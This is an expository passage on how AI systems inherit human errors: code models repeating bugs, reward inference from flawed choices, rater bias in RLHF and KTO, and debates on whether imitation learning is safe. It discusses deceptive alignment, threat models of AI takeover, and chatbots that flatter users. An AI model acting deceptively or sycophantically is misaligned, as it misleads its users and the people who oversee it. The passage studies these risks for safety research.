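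The results for Codex are harder to explain by memorization. Programmers had fixed all the bugs in the sample by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the training data in 2020 or later. Jesse and colleagues therefore expect that if the training data included this code at all, it mostly included the corrected version. Codex still wrote the bug twice as often as the fix. Uncorrected copies may have survived in other projects. Codex may also have reproduced the human mistake by imitating correct code, if the buggy line resembled what programmers usually and correctly write in similar places.

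The bugs that Codex reproduced had also lasted longer. They went unfixed through a median of 265 saved changes to their projects, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix. Codex may have reproduced the long-lived bugs because they had more time to spread into training data, but they may also have lasted because they look right to most programmers.

Jesse and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the code changes in their test data may not have been bug fixes, in which case the model's "bug" was acceptable code. Comparing a completion with both the original code and the correction is still much better than counting errors, because it identifies which human error the model repeated. But to show that the model learned the error from that human, researchers would also need to search the training data or test the model on code written after its training.

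### Does careless code lead to more careless code?

A model may also make mistakes because the text it is continuing looks like the work of someone who makes them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, predicts that a model trained to continue code will follow confused or insecure code with more of the same, even when it can do better. In its experiments, Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it did not. This gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

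We would expect all of this from an ideal imitator, which infers the writer's competence from the text so far, as with the two people writing sums. The same reasoning shows why an instruction may help so little. Suppose careful programmers get 2% of lines wrong and careless ones 20%, and the bugs so far make it 91% likely that the author is careless. At τ = 1, the imitator then gets 18.4% of lines wrong. Now suppose the file also contains a comment asking for correct code, and that such comments appear in 3% of careful programmers' files and 2% of careless ones'. The error rate falls only to 17.7%, because the comment is weak evidence that the author is careful.

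The gap may grow because larger models are better at detecting signs of a careless author, much as Maia-2 adjusts its chess mistakes to a player's rating. This fits better than the alternative explanation that buggy prompts confuse the model because they are unlike its training data. Public code contains plenty of bugs, and we would expect larger models to be less easily confused.

Some failures after buggy code have a different cause. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four small models programming problems with part of the solution already written. On one set of problems, the models solved 41% to 55% on the first attempt, but only 0.5% to 3.1% when a potential bug was introduced into the partial solution. With no partial solution, they solved 4% to 9%.

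Such a collapse could happen even if the models added no mistakes of their own. If a function that adds up a list starts its total at 1 instead of 0, the otherwise correct lines that usually follow give the wrong result. The paper conjectures that the models overlook small changes and continue with common patterns. If so, they fail to notice that the author was careless.

The effect of comments is ambiguous too. Jesse and colleagues used another program to write a comment describing the correct line, then added it to the prompt. This lowered Codex's ratio from 1.96 bugs per fix to 1.03. Even a comment describing the buggy line lowered it to 1.56. The researchers suggest that comments lead Codex to imitate well-documented, more reliable code.

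However, Codex reproduced more of the original bugs whether the comments described the buggy line or the correct one. With comments describing the correct line, bugs rose from 4,452 to 5,329 and fixes rose from 2,267 to 5,149. The comments probably gave the model information about the next line, so its output matched one of the two versions more often. If they had worked mainly as a sign of care, the number of bugs should have fallen. In the other two model families, comments describing the buggy line raised the ratio of bugs to fixes.

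### What instructions, filtering and tests can change

An instruction can make a model more cautious without making it more knowledgeable. On TruthfulQA, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the largest GPT-3 avoided falsehoods, but not how often its answers were both true and informative. Telling Codex that the next line contained a bug to fix lowered its ratio of bugs to fixes to 1.29, but the number of bugs rose to 6,228.

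Instructions may have more effect on post-trained models, which have learned to treat them as requests. But *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) describes a study in which ChatGPT, a post-trained model, kept producing vulnerabilities in its code even though it could recognise them.

Choosing among several completions has not helped much either. Guo and colleagues had seven models continue each file and selected the completion most similar to the others. Of the selected completions that resembled the bug or the fix, about 51% were closer to the fix, roughly the same as for a single model. Such a vote would be expected to fail if the models made the same error. A separate model trained on over 100,000 Java bug fixes did no better at choosing.

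Developers could instead filter the training data. Asare and colleagues recommend adding more code that avoids the vulnerabilities Copilot handles worst. Removing bad code is harder, because many bugs go unnoticed for years. Jesse and colleagues report that automatic code checkers could not detect the simple bugs in their collection. A cruder filter that favours well-maintained projects would still raise the share of code written by careful programmers. Measuring how much filtering helps would require training otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered code, which none of these studies did.

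Reinforcement learning on test results adds information that doesn't depend on what programmers usually write. Suppose a model is equally likely to write the bug and the fix, and training rewards code with 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. With a penalty strength λ of 0.25, the optimal model writes the fix about 55 times as often as the bug (e⁴ to 1). But if both versions pass, the odds stay even. Jesse and colleagues cite research in which the automatic checks that projects run on each change caught none of these simple bugs. Training on similar checks would presumably remove more obvious bugs but leave these.

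Human feedback can correct a false answer if the raters know it is false, but raters who share the misconception will reward the answer.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now old, and in these experiments they could only continue the text. A coding agent that runs its program may notice that the program reads p1 twice. Researchers could measure how much this helps by giving current agents files with bugs that programmers introduced after the models' training, and comparing the results with and without access to tests.

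## Learning what people want from choices that contain errors

An AI system that imitates programmers reproduces bugs they never meant to write. A system could instead infer what people were trying to achieve and help them achieve it. Researchers call the first step reward inference, where the reward is a numerical description of what someone wants, much like a utility. A system that has inferred a person's goal may pursue it more skilfully than she does, and in situations where it has no record of her behaviour. But to infer the goal, the system has to distinguish the behaviour that served it from her errors.

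### What a choice frequency leaves open

Suppose a woman's canteen sells soup and sandwiches at the same price, and she chooses soup on 73% of days. An imitator only has to order soup on 73% of days. To learn what she wants, an observer could apply the softmax rule, as with the commuter who cycled on 73 mornings out of 100, but this time without knowing the utilities:

β × (utility of soup − utility of sandwich) = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99

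This is one equation with two unknowns. If we measure utility in pounds, she may value soup £10 more than a sandwich and choose carelessly (β = 0.1), or value it 10p more and choose very precisely (β = 10). If someone else orders for her, paying an extra £2 for soup would be sensible in the first case and wasteful in the second.

Watching her at other prices would help. If soup cost £2 more, she would still choose it on 69% of days if she valued it £10 more, but almost never if she valued it 10p more. But this works only if she takes prices into account. If she never looks at them, she will keep choosing soup on 73% of days, and the observer will conclude that she would pay almost anything for it.

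β could even be negative. She might prefer sandwiches by £1 and have a β of −1, so that she tends to pick whatever she likes less. Prices would expose this if she were good at saving money. But if she also wanted to waste money and was bad at that too, her behaviour would be identical at every price.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases, so her behaviour is π = p(R). Even an observer who knows what she would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function from her behaviour alone, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour. For example, the planner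 could ignore the reward and always output π.

The machine could fall far short of the reward it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the largest possible.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations are hardly any longer:

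- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces this behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails.

A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost as simple, because the programs for the two differ by little more than a pair of minus signs. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, the sensible explanation of a chess player's moves may be that he wants to win but sometimes blunders. The reversed explanation is that he wants to lose but mistakenly plays moves that help him win, except when he blunders.

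Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They offer only informal arguments for this conjecture, but their main result doesn't depend on it. If it is false, the sensible explanation is still only as simple as the absurd ones.

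### Adding assumptions or other evidence

People routinely infer each other's goals, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, for example that a chess player who usually moves well is trying to win. Their theorem shows that reward inference depends on such assumptions, which can't be tested by observing behaviour, but it doesn't make the inference hopeless.

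Softmax choice with a positive β is one such assumption. It excludes the reversed explanation, and it works well if people's errors are only noise. An observer who knows that β is 1 would recover the true utilities of 2, 1 and 0 (up to a constant) from the choices of the unbiased traveller who crosses the city by bicycle, by taxi or on foot. A system acting for her could then always cycle, and so do better than she does herself. But the same observer would recover 2, 2.5 and 0 from the choices of the traveller who overvalues the taxi by 1.5. The system would then always take the taxi, and further observations would only make it more confident.

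Another approach is to list some likely biases and infer which of them the person has, together with her preferences. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for a tendency to discount the near future too steeply. This approach can work only if the list includes the true bias or something close to it. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks instead of listing them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that Shah's group found this difficult without prior knowledge.

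Tasks with known goals can supply some knowledge of the errors people make. Nearly everyone who plays rated chess wants to win, so Maia-2, which predicts players' mistakes, is in effect a planner for people with that goal. It could help tell whether a father who leaves his queen undefended is letting his daughter win. The blunder is weak evidence that he is if Maia-2 gives it a high probability for players of his rating, and much stronger evidence if that probability is 1%. This method assumes that people who want different things make similar errors, which is least certain where their goals are hardest to observe.

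An observer could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger. She decides to call (match his bet and compare hands). Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. Both calculations lead to the same action. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, which is itself a hard problem.

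Correctly inferring an irrational person's reward could still have an unwelcome result. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine maximising that reward would do better by taking decisions away from the person. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

### When the model of human error is wrong

Any practical system will use an imperfect model of human error, so it matters how much damage the imperfections do. This is hard to measure with real people because their true rewards are unknown. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) therefore used simulated people with known goals and biases. An ideal planner values each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Chan and colleagues altered one part of this calculation at a time to produce short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and other biases. An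 observer then watched up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about 64 possible reward functions.

When the observer assumed softmax choice but the simulated person had a different bias, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The observer concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one, or better. In many cases, the observer did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming softmax choice.

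Chan and colleagues also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about what someone wants than rational behaviour. If the woman in the canteen were perfectly rational, she would order soup every day whether she valued it 10p or £10 more than a sandwich. If she chooses noisily and the observer knows her β, the observer can work out the size of the difference from how often she orders soup. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer's average penalty was 1.383, compared with 1.386 (ln 4) without watching at all. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him, and merged otherwise. The penalty then fell to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of about 50%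 instead of 25%.

This benefit depends on knowing the bias accurately. In the simulations, the experimenters could tell the observer what the bias was, but nobody can do that when the observer is learning from a real person.

Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the worst case it can. When actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the squared error in the reward more than half of the largest possible value. But to prove this, they had to change the person's probabilities at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and a real bias would hardly do that. Under a smoothness condition that rules out such cases, they proved a more encouraging result:

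expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence is between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model predicts for her true reward. The constant c is larger when the choices constrain the reward more tightly. The condition means roughly that making soup better never makes her less likely to order it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. In their experiments, which included a simulated lunar landing and demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

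These findings are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, because the errors differ in size. If the traveller overvalues the taxi by 0.15, softmax inference will overvalue it by the same amount, and cycling will still come out best. If she overvalues it by 1.5, the system will choose the wrong option. Hong and colleagues therefore give a good reason to improve models of human error, but not to think softmax is already close enough. They also assume that the correct model would identify a unique reward, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

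### Habits that look like strong preferences

People repeat their past choices, which the softmax rule doesn't account for. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. A softmax model with a known reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent.

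Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to policies, which are whole ways of behaving:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person then most likely has a good policy, but she may have a slightly worse one and keep to it. The observer learns more about her policy from each action, so after four days the model predicts that she will take route A.

They tested the idea in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their model predicted real players' actions far better than the softmax model did. It was about as accurate as a model trained by imitation on much more data, although it had less than three minutes of play to learn a player's habits. When an AI player used it to cooperate with a simulated human, the pair also did better than when the AI used the softmax model.

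Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in advance, since everyone in Overcooked wants to deliver soup. They hope their model will also improve inference when the reward is unknown, and a calculation suggests how it might. Suppose a walker prefers either route A or route B by 1 unit, β is 1, and an observer starts out thinking the two preferences equally likely. If the walker chooses independently each day, each choice of A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by e, so four days raise them to about 55 to 1. If she chose once and then kept to that route without thinking about it again, four days give the same evidence as one, and the odds are only about 2.7 to 1. The observer still can't tell whether she likes the scenery on route A or has never tried route B, but treating the four days as one choice makes it less confident in a wrong answer.

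### Language models expect people to be rational

A language model that gives advice or interprets requests also needs some account of how people make choices. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 9,831 choices between gambles from an earlier experiment, in which at least 15 people had faced each choice. The models predicted what a participant would choose, immediately in one condition and after reasoning in the other. The table compares the predictions made after reasoning with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value.

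| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the expected-value rule. Every model therefore predicted more rational behaviour than people showed, and the gap was largest for the most capable models. When the models answered without reasoning, their predictions were further from the rule but generally no closer to people's choices. Results were similar when the models were asked to choose as if they were participants. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

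GPT-4o's predictions captured some of people's deviations from the expected-value rule, though far too few. If its own departures from the rule had been unrelated to people's choices, the correlation between its predictions and those choices would have been about 0.45 (0.94 × 0.48), but it was 0.61.

Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together, for example, suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over one. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes choosers are nearly rational. GPT-4o's rankings, made after reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's. When the options were electric shocks instead of sweets, people's rankings matched the rational model's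 less closely, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the rational model's (0.74).

So the language models resembled people in how they interpreted others' choices, but not in how people choose. This could make the models' mistakes hard to notice. For example, if an assistant wrongly concludes that someone who always takes taxis must love them, her friends may well think the same.

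Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned this assumption from books and articles whose editors had removed the writers' mistakes. They did not test this by changing the training data. Training to reason is another possible cause, since the models' predictions were much closer to the expected-value rule when they reasoned first.

### Whether newer models do the same

The models in that study date from 2024. The closest later evidence comes from a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100. In the usual version, whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly, they would all choose 0. Real players choose much higher numbers, so a good player has to predict how far the others will reason. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models often lost by playing "too smart",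 whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick among the models.

More recent reasoning models have been tested on their own choices rather than on their predictions of people's. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises its expected payoff, while people's choices correlated at only 0.14 with that agent's. No leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with people's. The exact figures depend heavily on the study's three basic pairs of gambles, which appear to be ones where people depart furthest from the maximising agent.

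Ge and colleagues also compared open models built from the same base model. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics chose much more like the maximising agent than the ordinary instruction-tuned version did. This supports the idea that training for mathematical reasoning makes models' choices more rational, regardless of what they learned from human text.

A model that maximises its own payoff may still predict that people won't maximise theirs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximised expected gains by default, but shifted in the same direction as people when asked to show an emotion. One model reasoned that it ought to gamble but would refuse because the user wanted it to act afraid. That model resembles the actress in Yudkowsky's comparison.

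Models told to imitate human error can also make too many errors. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), simulated participants told to behave in a biased way sometimes showed a strong preference for the status quo where real participants had shown none. In one test, about a third of the biases in the simulation were absent in the real participants. A model may be able to name human biases without being able to predict when they occur. Researchers could test whether the newest models still overestimate how rationally people choose by giving them the same gamble prediction task as the 2024 models.

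### Ratings as noisy choices

Reward inference may sound like a specialised method, but developers use a version of it whenever they train a chatbot on human ratings. From raters' choices between pairs of answers, they train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, so that its scores fit those choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952:

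P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

This is softmax choice between two options with β set to 1. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, A's fitted score is about 0.99 higher than B's.

The ambiguity is the same as in the canteen, but having many raters complicates it further. Each of the 100 raters might slightly prefer A and pick it 73% of the time, or 73 of them might always want A and 27 always want B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores in both cases, but a chatbot that always gives answer A would suit every rater in the first case and only 73 of them in the second.

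Developers next train the chatbot to earn high scores. At the optimum, this training multiplies the chatbot's earlier odds of giving one answer rather than another by exp(difference in score / λ), where λ is again the penalty strength. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer and λ is 0.25, a difference of 0.99 makes it give answer A about 98% of the time. Training on ratings can therefore remove much of the raters' noise, but it can also strengthen a bias they share. Suppose a truthful answer is really worth 1 more than a flattering one, but raters give flattery a bonus of 1.5. About 62% of them will prefer the flattering answer, and the trained chatbot will give it 88% of the time.

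### Biases that raters share

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a collection of human comparisons between answers, agreement with the user's stated views was one of the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. Selecting answers that reward models scored highly sometimes made the selected answers less truthful.

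A rater may choose a flattering but wrong answer because she prefers flattery to truth, or because she lacks the time or knowledge to discover the error. In the second case, her choice comes from bounded rationality. The comparison data don't distinguish between these explanations. Ratings are also not the only source of sycophancy, since Sharma and colleagues found some before reinforcement learning began.

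*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured a subtler bias, a preference for typical text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. The paper used base models to measure how probable each answer was. When raters had judged two answers equally correct, they tended to rate the more probable one as more helpful.

The paper represents this bias by adding a term to the true reward:

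r = r_true + t × ln p

Here p is the probability of the answer before reward training, and t is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

q ∝ p^(1 + t/λ) × exp(r_true/λ)

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and only the power of p matters. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that t and λ are both 0.5. The power is then 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. This is the same as sharpening whole answers, except that no user chose it and the change stays in the model. It may be one reason post-trained models vary less than people do. But the formula describes an ideal optimum, so it can't be used to work out how much of the lost variety in a real chatbot comes from raters.

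### Training methods that build in human distortions

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues used raters' psychology as a design principle in *KTO* (2024), whereas most developers treat it as a source of error. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory combines loss aversion with the idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and respond less to each further gain or loss.

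KTO needs each answer to be labelled only as good or bad, not compared with another answer. Let x be how far training has raised the logarithm of an answer's probability, minus a reference point based on the average change across answers. KTO values a good answer at G × S(x) and a bad one at B × [1 − S(x)], where S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−λx)) is an S-shaped curve. Training maximises the average value. The curve flattens at both ends, like the value curve in prospect theory, and setting B larger than G represents loss aversion.

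Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers using the Bradley–Terry formula. KTO performed as well as DPO or better in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, although the verdicts it learns from each contain less information than a comparison.

The two methods treat disagreement differently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, the model initially gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, and λ is 1. At its optimum, DPO multiplies the initial odds by 60/40, so the model gives A only 27% of the time. For KTO, suppose that a share s of raters call an answer good. With equal weights of 1, its average value is

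s × S(x) + (1 − s) × [1 − S(x)] = (1 − s) + (2s − 1) × S(x)

This increases with x whenever s is above one half. KTO therefore trains a model towards whatever the majority approves of, with the same strengths and weaknesses as a vote among demonstrators.

KTO's success is weak evidence that raters follow prospect theory. The usual setting gives good and bad answers equal weight, which leaves out loss aversion. With the human ratio of about 2.25, training would favour an answer only if at least 69% of raters approved of it. The flat ends of the curve also have a purely technical benefit, because they limit the influence of verdicts the model can't fit, many of which may be wrong. KTO also doesn't train a model to choose as people do. The distortion affects how much each verdict counts, so a model trained this way could still learn to choose between gambles perfectly rationally.

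*Humanline* (2025), co-written by Ethayarajh, extends the idea to how people perceive probabilities. Models usually improve more when they train on answers they have just generated than on a fixed set of older ones. *Humanline* attributes this to people judging a model by what they think it is likely to say, an impression that fresh answers reflect better. The paper also argues that clipping, which limits how much one training step can change the model, resembles the way people distort probabilities. It builds such distortions into several training methods, including DPO and KTO. With these changes, models trained on older answers matched models trained on fresh ones at following instructions and at mathematics.

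This result is useful to developers because generating fresh answers takes a lot of compute, but it is weaker evidence for the psychological explanation. Engineers introduced clipping to keep training stable, and stability alone could account for the improvement, especially in mathematics, where an automatic check can decide whether an answer is correct without involving anyone's perception. Researchers could test the psychological explanation by measuring how strongly a group of raters distorts probabilities, then checking whether training works best when the built-in distortion has the same strength.

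## Whether an AI system should imitate people

An AI system could do what people would do in its place instead of inferring their goals. It would inherit some of their errors and might also inherit their restraint. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable system of this kind would be safe and how useful it would be.

### The safety case for imitation

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training penalises poor imitation. The argument is only about extinction, so an imitator that made ordinary human mistakes would not refute it.

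Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which depend on some part of the imitator acquiring a goal of its own. Yudkowsky, for example, argued that anything that can simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. An imitator that predicts a factory manager's emails may have to calculate which orders would get a computer built. But it uses the calculation only to predict her next word, and it sends an order only if she might well have sent it.

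Another objection is that part of the network might imitate people during training only to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal once the system is in use. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility, called deceptive alignment, in 2019. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would need to believe that its outputs affect a lasting world outside the computer, though it would never have observed this. They also argue that its only useful work in training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler that always approves. They admit that this second reply depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

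Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, imagined an imitator that takes itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that it would be imitating the story's author, who has no workable plan for taking over the world. This is a good answer to the worry about world domination but a weaker one for smaller harms, because a thriller writer may know how to write an email that tricks someone out of a password.

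### Unwilling or unable

When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted a draft of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has ever controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so history contains no evidence about what people would do with that much power. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would make them powerful enough to be dangerous.

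Grilo replied that most people stop wanting more at some point, and that someone given $10 million would rather invest it safely than gamble on reaching $10 trillion. He also expected many imitators to exist at once and gain power gradually, which would make it hard for one to dominate. Barnett thought that at least a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could. Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people actively want humanity to die out, so it matters whom an AI imitates.

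Barnett is right that the historical argument can't distinguish restraint from inability. If people hold back partly because they cannot find a plan that would succeed, the safety case depends partly on their bounded rationality. An accurate imitator would also fail to find the plan, but imitators do not always keep their demonstrators' limits. Two of the ChessFormer models outplayed everyone they had learned from. Removing blunders from club chess is very different from seizing power, but the result shows that training only on human data does not guarantee that a model will have human limits.

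### Imitating a planner

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that an AI system might learn to plan by imitating people without learning their limits. A flexible model biased towards simple explanations should learn something like the process behind people's decisions, which includes planning, but it won't learn that process exactly. A person may plan only a few years ahead, or want only a limited amount of anything, and the model might learn to plan without those bounds. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, since small errors of imitation may be harmless and developers could choose models that are less likely to plan.

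Cohen and Hutter answer that the training data show that people do not plan without limit. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper does not first take over the world to make sure that it turns out well. An imitator might find a few situations in which people happened to act optimally, but a model in which people plan without limit only in those situations would be needlessly complicated.

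Evidence from chess supports this answer where data are plentiful. Stockfish plays far better than people but predicted their moves less accurately than the Maia models did. A model trained to predict human moves would therefore have a higher loss if it left out human limits. The results for Maia-2 are less reassuring, because at beginner settings the model had more ability than its moves showed, and later training could bring that ability out.

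Krueger raised a further possibility in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post proposing that AI that imitates people could be a safe alternative to other advanced AI. A neural network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the limits of human planning, so in the meantime it would plan better than the people it imitates. This seems most worrying if developers let the system act before training is complete, or if it encounters situations too rare for training to have taught it those limits.

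### When a machine can copy only the failures

*Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, considers a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Christiano sees a great advantage in this, because the system "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano answers three objections to training AI systems to imitate people. The first is that nobody is ever in the AI's situation, but he says a person could provide examples by operating the machine remotely. The second is that people may be bad at the task, but he says they could use one AI system to help produce examples for training another. The third is that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve a problem. He replies that a predictor can use planning programs to work out what the person would do.

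The objection he finds decisive concerns abilities that the person has and the machine lacks. Suppose someone stacks blocks in three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. We would like the robot to stack slowly, but the person never does that, so by many natural measures the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The KL divergence of its behaviour from the person's is then ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, whereas any chance of stacking slowly makes it infinite.

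The penalty usually used to train language models swaps the two roles in the divergence. This doesn't solve the problem. The robot never stacks in three seconds, so this divergence is infinite whatever the robot does.

*Just Imitate Humans?* replies to Christiano that a good predictor would learn everything people do that it is able to learn. On this view, wanting it to complete the task in some other way is just wishing for a safe AI that is better than an imitator. The reply underestimates the problem, because a robot that could copy only a surgeon's slips would be dangerous even though it did nothing the surgeon doesn't do.

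Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise either a goal inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces what was intended. The first option brings back the difficulty of inferring goals from flawed choices, and the second brings back the raters' biases.

### Human errors in many fast copies

*Just Imitate Humans?* proposes recording the keyboard responses of a group of contented people who try to follow instructions, then training a system to respond as they would. Its author hoped that many such imitators, thinking much faster than people do, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. But an error rate that is tolerable in one person may be too high at that scale. Someone who makes ten important decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 disastrously wrong causes a disaster about once every three years. A thousand copies of that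 person, each working a hundred times as fast, would cause a hundred disasters a day.

Letting the copies vote would remove her random errors but not her biases, because every copy has them. An organisation made up of her copies would therefore lack the partial protection that different people provide against one member's blind spot.

An AI that imitates a person may also face situations that the person never did. Commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* warned that people are not necessarily safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so faithful imitations would not necessarily be safe either. For example, an employee who has never handled money leaves no record of whether she would steal it. An AI imitating her would have to guess, and if she would have stolen, a correct guess would lead the AI to steal too.

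*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* argues that language models may also copy anger, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which appeared to get angry with a user. The author worries that a capable system might set itself a goal in imitation of anger and then pursue it intelligently, but concedes that such behaviour seems fairly easy to train away. One commenter questioned whether models' reasoning is as fragile as the post suggests, since a model that has to predict conclusions without seeing the steps may develop its own ways of reasoning.

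Copying people's errors also takes effort. Another commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that an imitator wastes resources on quirks, such as a picture that happens to trigger a memory, whereas an agent pursuing a goal models only what it needs. People might therefore build dangerous agents before accurate imitators. The author replied that an imitator has to model people only in the situations it will face. That reduces the effort, but it doesn't help separate the useful parts of people's behaviour in those situations from the quirks.

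### Quantilizers

Some designs use human behaviour to limit an optimiser but don't copy that behaviour exactly. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises one such design, the quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution D, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and chooses among these with probability proportional to D. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it approaches maximising expected utility over the actions the person might take.

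Because the quantilizer rescales the retained probabilities by 1/q, it never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the person would. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

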